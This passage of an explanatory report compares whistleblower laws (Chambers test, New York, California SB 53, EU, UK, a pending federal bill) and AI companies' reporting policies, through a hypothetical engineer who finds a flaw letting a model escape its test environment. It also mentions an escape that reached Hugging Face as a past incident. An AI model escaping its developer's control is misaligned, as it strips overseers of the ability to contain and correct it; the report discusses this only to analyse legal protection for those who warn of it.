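The main alternative to requiring a legal violation is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger". State legislatures and the sponsors of AI bills have borrowed this phrase from the 1978 law on federal employees, so how courts have read it matters to Helen even though she doesn't work for the government.

The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police. In 2003 she told the *Washington Post* that her force had too few officers and that accidents had increased on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. Her employer dismissed her. In 2008 a federal appeals court said that whether a danger is substantial and specific depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. A danger that would cause harm only under speculative or improbable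 conditions does not qualify. The court later held that the law protected her statement about the parkway, and the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered her reinstatement in 2011.

Sayidali and colleagues are therefore right that the standard does not require a catastrophe, since a few more road accidents were enough to meet it. The likelihood of harm is a greater obstacle for AI warnings, because many concern a small chance of an enormous loss. Multiplying the chance by the size of the loss might show that the danger is large, but a judge who follows the Chambers test could still reject the warning as speculative, however many lives are at stake.

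Helen can improve her position by being precise. Suppose she estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of escape each time the company runs the test. That sounds remote, but if the company plans 200 runs over the next month, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = about 18 per cent

Helen can also point to a particular flaw, a log and a date. A colleague who warns that some future model will escape human control may describe a much greater harm, but he would find it far harder to show that the danger is specific. The escape that reached Hugging Face also helps Helen, because her employer can no longer argue that such things happen only in theory.

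### New York and California

New York's Labor Law 740 would protect Helen better than any federal law if she worked in New York. Since January 2022 it has covered employees who reasonably believe that their employer's activity breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and many individual contractors. They can report the activity to a supervisor or to a public body, such as a regulator, a police force or a legislature. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before they go to a public body, but there are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious.

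Employees have two years to sue under the New York law. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs and a penalty of up to $10,000, and can add punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously. The law also treats a threat to contact the immigration authorities as retaliation, which would matter to Daniel, the employee in the earlier example whose visa is tied to his job.

Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that otherwise mostly protect only reports of legal violations. Illinois is also an exception, because its whistleblower law has also covered substantial and specific dangers since January 2025.

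California is home to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only if they report a suspected breach of a law or regulation. In 2025 the state passed SB 53, which sets safety duties for frontier AI developers and has protected some of their employees since January 2026. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53 protects two kinds of report:

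- that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk"
- that the developer has broken SB 53 itself

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type the law lists, such as a model evading its developer's control. Helen's concern fits that type, but she also needs reasonable grounds to believe that an escape could cause harm on that scale.

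The threshold depends on the size of the harm, so it can exclude a danger with greater expected damage than one it covers. Suppose one employee sees a 1 in 100 chance of an escape that would cause $2 billion in damage, and another sees a near-certain escape that would cause $100 million. Only the first danger could meet the threshold, even though its expected damage is $20 million and the second's is about $100 million.

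The protection for reporting dangers also applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Helen probably qualifies because she tests the model. A network engineer who noticed the same strange traffic might not qualify, and a contractor would not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

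Other parts of SB 53 partly address this criticism. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If Helen's company had promised in its framework to test models in isolation, ignoring the flaw could break SB 53. She could then report a violation without estimating any deaths. So could the network engineer, because California's general law protects any employee who reports a breach of a state statute. The narrow definition matters most when the company has kept all its promises and the danger remains. Tying protection to a company's promises also gives companies a reason to make them vague.

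Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and listed the whistleblower protections among the bill's merits. A defender of the bill could add that the people who run safety tests are best placed to judge those tests, and that a high threshold keeps ordinary product complaints out of court.

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and must tell its officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. In the federal surveys, employees who saw wrongdoing but did not report it often said they expected nothing to happen. Monthly updates address that expectation, though they do not oblige the company to fix anything. If an employer retaliates, the employee can ask a court to order it to stop and can recover her legal costs. The burden of proof resembles that of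 Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union also protects reports of lawbreaking, but its AI Act turns more dangers into breaches of the law. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and since 2 August 2026 these have included the AI Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, as well as colleagues who help them report. If an employer harms a whistleblower, it has to prove that it acted for a reason other than the report. National courts can order temporary relief and compensation, and a contract cannot take these rights away.

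If Helen worked in Paris, she could point to the AI Act's rule that developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control over a model as one of these risks. Ignoring an escape route might therefore be illegal in France, though it would break no law in most of the United States. The directive covers reasonable suspicions, including suspicions about breaches that are very likely to occur, so Helen would not need proof.

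The weak point in Helen's case is that the model is still being tested, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under the European Commission's guidance, however, the duty to manage systemic risk lasts through a model's whole life, including its development. A court might have to decide whether the exemption or the duty applies to Helen's model.

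The directive lets Helen report internally or to an authority, in either order. She can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. None of the American laws described above gives a private employee that right.

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, and staff can reply through a secure inbox. An engineer in San Francisco can use it too, but the EU's whistleblower directive probably would not stop a Californian employer from dismissing her.

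British law differs more sharply because it has never required a breach of the law. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that their information is in the public interest and tends to show one of six kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One is that somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The Act sets no minimum number of victims and applies to every industry.

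The difficult word for Helen is "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), which concerned a possible breach of a legal duty, an appeal tribunal held that "likely" means more probable than not. If tribunals applied the same reading to dangers, her 18 per cent chance of an escape would not be enough, and the chance of an escape that hurt people could be lower still. She could still be protected if she was wrong about the odds, because her belief only has to be reasonable.

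British workers can report to their employer, or to a "prescribed person" on an official list if they also reasonably believe the allegation is substantially true. The list consists largely of regulators for particular areas, such as workplace safety or data protection, so an AI engineer has to find one whose remit covers the concern. It also includes members of parliament. Reports to the press have to meet stricter conditions. A worker who wins at an employment tribunal can receive compensation with no upper limit, and the law voids any agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure.

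### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would give AI employees a federal right similar to New York's. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any business, so it would apply to a bank that uses AI as well as to OpenAI.

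Employees could report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security failure that could allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. A violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting employees who disclose a danger. The bill's wording is slightly narrower, because it defines the violation as a failure to respond to the danger. If Helen discovers the flaw on Monday, tells her manager the same day and loses her job on Tuesday, the company's lawyers could argue that she reported no violation, because the company had not yet failed to respond when she spoke. A judge might well reject this argument, since it would punish the employees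 who report fastest, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the danger to the definition of a violation. The security provision might also protect Helen if the flaw could let an outsider reach the model.

The bill would protect reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to act. It would not protect reports to journalists, so Chambers, who spoke to a newspaper, would have had no protection. It is unclear whether the bill would cover reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, because the center is not a regulator. Its staff may be among the officials best able to understand Helen's logs.

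An employee who won would get her job back, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. The bill bars employers from using a contract to remove these rights or to force a dispute into private arbitration. It also covers retaliation against former employees, which could include cancelling their shares. Grassley's office says in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage employees from approaching the government.

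Under the bill, an employee must first complain to the Labor Department through the procedure for airline employees, which has a 90-day deadline. She can sue only after waiting 180 days for a decision. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives a six-year time limit, but that limit applies to the lawsuit, not the complaint. Unless Congress changes the text, an employee who waits four months to see a lawyer may lose her claim.

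Legal 500 notes that the bill offers no financial reward. Rewards appear to increase reporting of fraud, but they would not help Helen unless her employer had broken a law.

### Why the bill had not passed by December 2026

The bill went to the Senate committee responsible for labour, and 22 groups wrote to its chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also praise it for covering contractors, although the 2025 bill already did.

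The defence bill then stalled in the Senate. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, a vote to open debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, after Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the level of funding. The dispute had nothing to do with whistleblowers, but it blocked the amendment because senators cannot vote on a floor amendment to a bill they are not debating.

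In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass the separate bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* describes negotiators working on a final defence bill, and at the start of December lawmakers were still trying to add provisions to it. The negotiators could include the whistleblower text even though the Senate never voted on it.

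Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Grassley will therefore lose his chairmanship, but half of the bill's original sponsors will be in the majority.

### What rival federal bills would do to state protections

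A federal law can also override, or "pre-empt", state laws on the same subject. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, makes the usual argument that a single national standard would spare companies a patchwork of state rules. In December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress, signing an executive order that directed federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's governor replied that an executive order cannot block a state.

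In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws. The draft also included whistleblower protections, which IAPP's *A view from DC* compares to those in state frameworks for frontier developers.

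Commentators disagreed about which state laws the draft would pre-empt. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that it could pre-empt three state laws on frontier developers, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says it would leave the California and Illinois laws in place. DLA Piper's reading is more cautious and fits better with what the two sponsors did next.

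In July they introduced a narrower bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no section on whistleblowers and says that the bill's pre-emption clause is aimed at SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Employees could therefore lose state protections without getting federal ones, though the text of the clause suggests they would lose less than the summary implies.

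The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The transparency clause concerns disclosure "by a developer". Helen herself makes the disclosure when she writes to the attorney general, so California's ban on retaliating against her would probably survive. Laws that don't single out AI developers, including New York's Labor Law 740, would also survive.

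The indirect effect could be larger. SB 53 protects employees who report that a developer has broken it. If Congress removed the state-law duty to follow a published safety framework, employees would have far fewer violations to report under it. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal duty, and a Californian who reported a breach of that duty could rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In a state that gives private employees no such right, the new duty would come with no protection for those who report a breach. Passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as well would close this gap, because every breach of the new federal duties would count as an AI violation.

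These details may change. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

### The case against broad protection

The objections to protecting reports of lawful dangers mainly concern secrecy and the quality of the reports.

An employee who wants to explain a danger may have to describe an AI company's training methods and its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. These are among the company's most valuable assets, and a rival would pay a great deal for them. The bill's supporters can reply that it protects only "lawful" acts, and only reports to the government or to people within the company. Helen could describe the flaw to a regulator but not post the weights online.

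The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. If Helen reports a danger that breaks no law, she may not have this immunity. Her employer could then claim that her report misused its secrets and so was not a "lawful" act. Congress could solve this by extending the immunity to reports that the new Act protects.

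A detailed account of a model's weaknesses could harm national security if a foreign government obtained it. The bill allows reports to any member of Congress, but few congressional offices can store such material safely. Congress dealt with a similar problem by directing intelligence employees' classified complaints to inspectors general and the intelligence committees, and it could create a similar secure channel for AI reports. Secrecy is also a security risk, because officials cannot protect the country from a dangerous flaw if the only people who know about it are afraid to tell the government.

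Employers might also face meritless claims, which became much more common in the Hamburg experiment when any report brought protection. A broad standard may lead to more of these claims, since almost any powerful AI system poses some danger that an employee could cite.

Requiring a reasonable belief should filter out many of these claims. The bill would not protect an employee who knew that her report was false, as the players in Hamburg did. An employer also wins if it can clearly show that it would have dismissed the person anyway, which is easier with a record of poor work from before the report. These safeguards work less well when experts disagree in good faith. Helen and her manager may both be reasonable, and a court would then have to protect her without deciding who was right about the model.

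Another objection is that employees could use the law to continue an argument they have lost, since somebody will usually disagree with a company's decision about whether to launch a product. The bill would forbid the company to punish Helen for telling certain people about the tests, but it would not let her stop the testing. The company could carry on unless the government had some other power to intervene.

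The strongest of these objections concern how officials receive and handle reports, so they support secure channels, trained staff and quick screening more than limiting protection to reports of illegal conduct. A harder problem is that many AI warnings are speculative. A standard that protected every sincere forecast of disaster would protect many mistaken ones, but the Chambers test may exclude warnings about the unlikely catastrophes that worry some AI researchers most.

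### How the laws compare

The last column applies each law to Helen, assuming that she works where it applies.

| Law | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies | Helen's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs | Protected only if the company misled investors |
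| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC, including about unlisted companies | Breaches of securities law | SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs | Protected only if the company misled investors and she told the SEC |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | SEC | SEC penalties for the company; no right to sue | Her contract can't stop her from telling the SEC about a misleading statement |
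| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, many contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers | Managers, public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, penalty, sometimes punitive damages | Probably protected if the danger is specific enough |
| California SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Dangers from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Court orders, legal costs | Protected if an escape could reach the threshold or the company broke its framework |
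| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, applicants, shareholders | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Temporary relief, compensation | Uncertain while the model is still under test |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers in any industry | Breaches of law; likely dangers to health or safety | Employer, prescribed persons, sometimes the public | Uncapped compensation | Protected if she reasonably believes harm is likely |
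| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law by early December 2026) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security flaws; breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation | Probably protected once the company has failed to respond |

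## Reporting channels and employment agreements at AI companies

When no law protects an employee who warns of a danger, the risk she takes depends on her contracts and the company's promises. Until 2024, a contract could make criticising OpenAI very expensive, even for former employees.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that is "vested" once an employee has worked long enough to earn it. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested equity. The agreement never expired, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* adds that people could lose millions of dollars by refusing to sign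 or by later breaking the agreement.

Most whistleblowers face an uncertain risk of retaliation, but the paperwork specified this loss. In the earlier example, a contract that made Daniel's loss certain would raise his expected loss from 80 units to 200. Unlike the employees in the stock-option study, people who had left OpenAI could also lose their equity even if the company's value didn't fall.

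Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. His refusal put about $2 million in equity at risk, according to AIWI's history of his case. Engadget reported that at least one former employee who refused said the lost equity was worth several times their family's net worth. Kokotajlo risked the money to remain free to criticise OpenAI, whether or not the criticism achieved anything. His choice fits the finding that moral satisfaction can outweigh a large personal loss, but he is one person, and nobody has published a count of how many others signed.

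OpenAI reversed its position within days of the Vox report. It told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the clause from its standard exit documents and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. If nobody had lost equity, Kokotajlo ultimately lost nothing by refusing to sign, but he and his colleagues had to decide while they believed that the threat was real.

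In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders said the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. The complaint also alleged that employees had to give up any whistleblower award, the kind of term for which the SEC had fined Monolith Resources under Rule 21F-17. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent disclosures to regulators. Even a company that allowed every report to a regulator, and so complied with the SEC's rule, could still pay former employees not to criticise it in public.

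### Terms at other companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, asked developers in its winter 2025 survey whether their agreements contained terms that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. Anthropic said its agreements contained no such terms. Google DeepMind said its clauses limited only public disclosure. OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures but not reports made internally or to regulators. It also said it used non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides had agreed to them. These are the companies' own descriptions, so an employee would have to read her contract to confirm what it restricts.

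After Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of public policy, published the memoir *Careless People*, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting it. Transformer reported that on stage in London, she sealed her lips and let her host answer whenever the conversation approached Facebook. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. Her book was not about AI safety, but Meta's AI researchers can see how the company treats former employees who criticise it.

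### How OpenAI handles a report

According to the web page for OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, the company opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, a month before the exit agreements became public. It published the policy that October and replaced it with a longer version in January 2026, shortly after SB 53 took effect. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets out different procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns.

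| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy; health and safety risks at work | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society |
| Where to report it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion first; Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
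| Who examines it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal | Compliance, with subject experts |
| What they try to find out | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people made the decision with enough information |
| Possible result | Disciplinary action; changes to company procedures | No change, or referral to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee |
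| Deadlines | OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days | None; Compliance tells the employee when the review has ended |

Suppose Helen, the engineer who found a flaw in a test environment, works at OpenAI and reports the flaw as a safety concern. Compliance would check whether the responsible managers had considered the flaw and had enough information to judge it. If the managers had read her logs and judged the risk to be small, the review could end with the flaw still in place. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation and that some employees will remain dissatisfied with the outcome.

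If someone deliberately broke one of OpenAI's safety policies in the tests, Helen could report misconduct, and an investigator would have to decide whether a breach had occurred. Like most American whistleblower laws, the policy therefore offers a stronger procedure for reporting broken rules than for reporting dangers that don't violate any rule. The weaker procedure could still help Helen, because someone other than her manager would look at the flaw and could take it to the board.

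OpenAI says it cannot identify people who use the Integrity Line, even when it exchanges messages with them. But if only four engineers have read the logs, Helen's manager may still guess that she made the report.

Helen could also report to a government authority, such as the SEC, Congress or the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. OpenAI promises not to retaliate if she does so in good faith. The main policy does not extend this promise to reports made to journalists or non-profit safety groups, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. In an appendix for EU countries, OpenAI acknowledges that the law there sometimes protects public disclosures.

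### Anthropic and the companies without a published policy

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes a narrower policy, which Anthropic published in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. Employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service. The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies.

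Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also mentions an internal emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services and an internal forum for suggesting safety improvements. At Anthropic, Helen could use the anonymous channel if the tests seemed to break the Responsible Scaling Policy. Otherwise, she might have only the forum. At OpenAI, she could report any good-faith safety concern through the anonymous line.

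The scope of Anthropic's channel also depends on what the company has promised. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development as their models approached dangerous limits. Once Anthropic removes a duty to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, an employee can no longer report a failure to pause as a breach of the policy.

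Anthropic's policy is stronger than OpenAI's in one respect. Anthropic promises to check compliance through monitoring and internal and external reviews, while OpenAI's policy contains no similar promise.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their policies in late January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel, but not to publish their policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Google has a public code of conduct that lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI says it keeps its policy private because the policy "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy also applies mainly to its own workers.

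### When the company's lawyers receive the report

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) invited employees to report misconduct to any member of the legal team. This creates a conflict of interest, because a company's lawyers must act for the company. If an employee tells an in-house lawyer about a flaw, loses her job and then sues, that lawyer's department will help defend the company against her.

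The conflict also affects what evidence a court could see. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers. The privilege belongs to the company, so OpenAI could try to withhold records of Helen's conversations with its lawyers even if she wanted a court to see them. AIWI notes that OpenAI has not promised to refrain from doing this in retaliation cases. Helen could still testify about the flaw, because privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts.

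Companies have good reasons to involve lawyers, who can recognise a legal breach that an engineer might miss and warn a manager that dismissing the employee would be illegal. The conflict would be smaller if lawyers advised on reports but somebody else received and investigated them. OpenAI moved in this direction in 2026 by putting Compliance in charge of the process, but employees can still report misconduct to Legal, and AIWI could not establish how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and senior executives.

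NAVEX, an outside hotline, can hide an Anthropic employee's name, but her report still goes to the executive responsible for the policy she says the company has broken, so the conflict of interest remains.

### What the outside ratings measure

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, to persuade AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* rates transparency at three levels. A company reaches level 0 by disclosing that it has a policy, level 1 by publishing the policy, and level 2 by publishing results, such as the number of reports and what happened to the people who made them. All six companies in the first ratings (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral) reached level 0, but only OpenAI reached level 1 and none reached level 2. Anthropic later published part of its policy. The ratings don't measure quality, so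 a company could reach level 2 by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation.

AIWI also compared the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy with international standards, with help from academics, lawyers and a former Apple employee, and made 13 recommendations. In January 2026 it found that the new version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI had told AIWI that it was already revising the policy, so the improvements may not be a response to AIWI's advice.

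AIWI praised the new deadlines in OpenAI's policy, but the policy states them only for reports of misconduct, not for safety concerns. AIWI also found that the policy did not mention several duties under SB 53, including monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may carry out these duties, but employees cannot tell from the policy whether it does.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scores companies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria in five groups. A company's overall score is the average of its five group scores.

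| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation of reports | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Monitoring and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions on AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

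Of the three Chinese companies rated, Alibaba scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The three highest-scoring companies differed too little to matter. They all did well on how and what employees can report, but badly on what happens after a report. That is a serious weakness, because people who see wrongdoing often stay silent when they believe reporting it won't change anything.

These scores predate the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published in December and January. If OpenAI's new deadlines raised its acknowledgment and feedback scores from 0 to 10 each, its investigation score would rise from 2.2 to 6.2 and its overall score from 4.8 to 5.6. This assumption is generous because the deadlines don't cover safety concerns.

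The scores also depend on what companies chose to tell the Future of Life Institute. Google came first overall although it had not published its full policy. It told the Institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives a final outcome within 90, but it scored only 0 and 2 for those deadlines. OpenAI scored 10 for protecting disclosures to the media, although the part of its policy that it cited covers only government agencies. It is therefore unclear how much weight the Institute gave to the companies' statements.

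The Institute's 2026 index uses a broader measure. Seven experts graded each company's governance and accountability using four indicators, three of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so readers can't treat these as grades for whistleblowing alone.

### The case for reporting internally

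OpenAI encourages staff to report internally so that it can find and fix problems early. It also argues that understanding a safety concern often requires a lot of context. Helen's colleagues already know how the test environment works, but a regulator might need weeks to learn it. OpenAI also says that a decision can be reasonable even if some employees disagree with it. According to Transformer, executives also fear that their companies will become unmanageable, or that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

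These arguments are reasonable, and the hotline records described earlier give them some support, since companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and lower fines. AIWI also accepts that researchers will naturally discuss most concerns with colleagues first. But the arguments support having a good internal channel and don't justify keeping its rules secret. *Call on AI Companies*, the post that launched AIWI's campaign, points out that a whistleblowing policy describes procedures and contains no trade secrets.

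Internal reporting also can't help the public if the company decides to accept a danger. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI said that it had no written policy requiring it to tell outside authorities when tests showed that a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. A regulator might then learn of the danger only from an employee.

The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels. AIWI supports this by noting that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. But if 95 per cent of all whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up 95 per cent of retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky, so the figure does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous. The stronger reason for caution is that some laws, such as Dodd-Frank,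 protect employees only after they have reported to the right authority, so AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before making a serious report is sensible.

### Why employees may not trust a good policy

Employees may not know a policy exists, or may doubt the company will follow it. In AIWI's interviews with current and former staff of frontier developers, many did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One expected using it to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another said managers would automatically learn if an employee took the whistleblowing training. AIWI gives no sample size, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing organisation, so the interviews can't show how common these fears are.

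A company's promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce. Contracts at American technology companies often state that internal policies do not limit the employer's freedom to dismiss people. If no whistleblower law covers Helen's report, she may be unable to sue if the company breaks its promise. Companies could fix this by making the promise a binding term of the employment contract.

Employees also learn from how a company treats critics. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, told Transformer that an AI company he did not name had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

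In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Balesni's account that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

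OpenAI's policy does not settle the dispute, because its promise about outside reports covers government authorities but not independent safety groups such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Yet OpenAI works with such groups and had let METR examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the letter, in which the three say that they acted within "the working norms of the time" and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, OpenAI could reduce that fear by writing down what its researchers may discuss with outside safety groups and who has to approve it.

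## Disclosures by AI company employees, 2024 to 2026

Under the 1985 definition, a whistleblower reports an employer's illegal, immoral or illegitimate practice to someone who may be able to act on it. Many of the best-known AI insiders instead resigned, warned publicly that AI is dangerous, or signed a petition, though journalists and politicians often call any employee who criticises an AI company a whistleblower.

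### Whistleblowing, resignation, dissent and petition

Resignations, public dissent, petitions and whistleblowing differ in how much information they give other people. A researcher who resigns without explanation reveals nothing about the company. One who posts that AI may kill everyone is dissenting publicly by expressing an opinion. People who sign a petition ask for a change and usually rely on facts already known. A whistleblower supplies information about a practice that others can then check.

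One person can do several of these at once. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and expressed dissent by saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that his team was short of computing power. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the company's total. This complaint comes closer to whistleblowing, because a board member could have checked how much the team received.

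The table sorts the main cases by form.

| Form | Who and when | Subject | Channel | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | Former OpenAI employee, 2024 | Unapproved test of GPT-4 | Press | Microsoft withdrew its denial |
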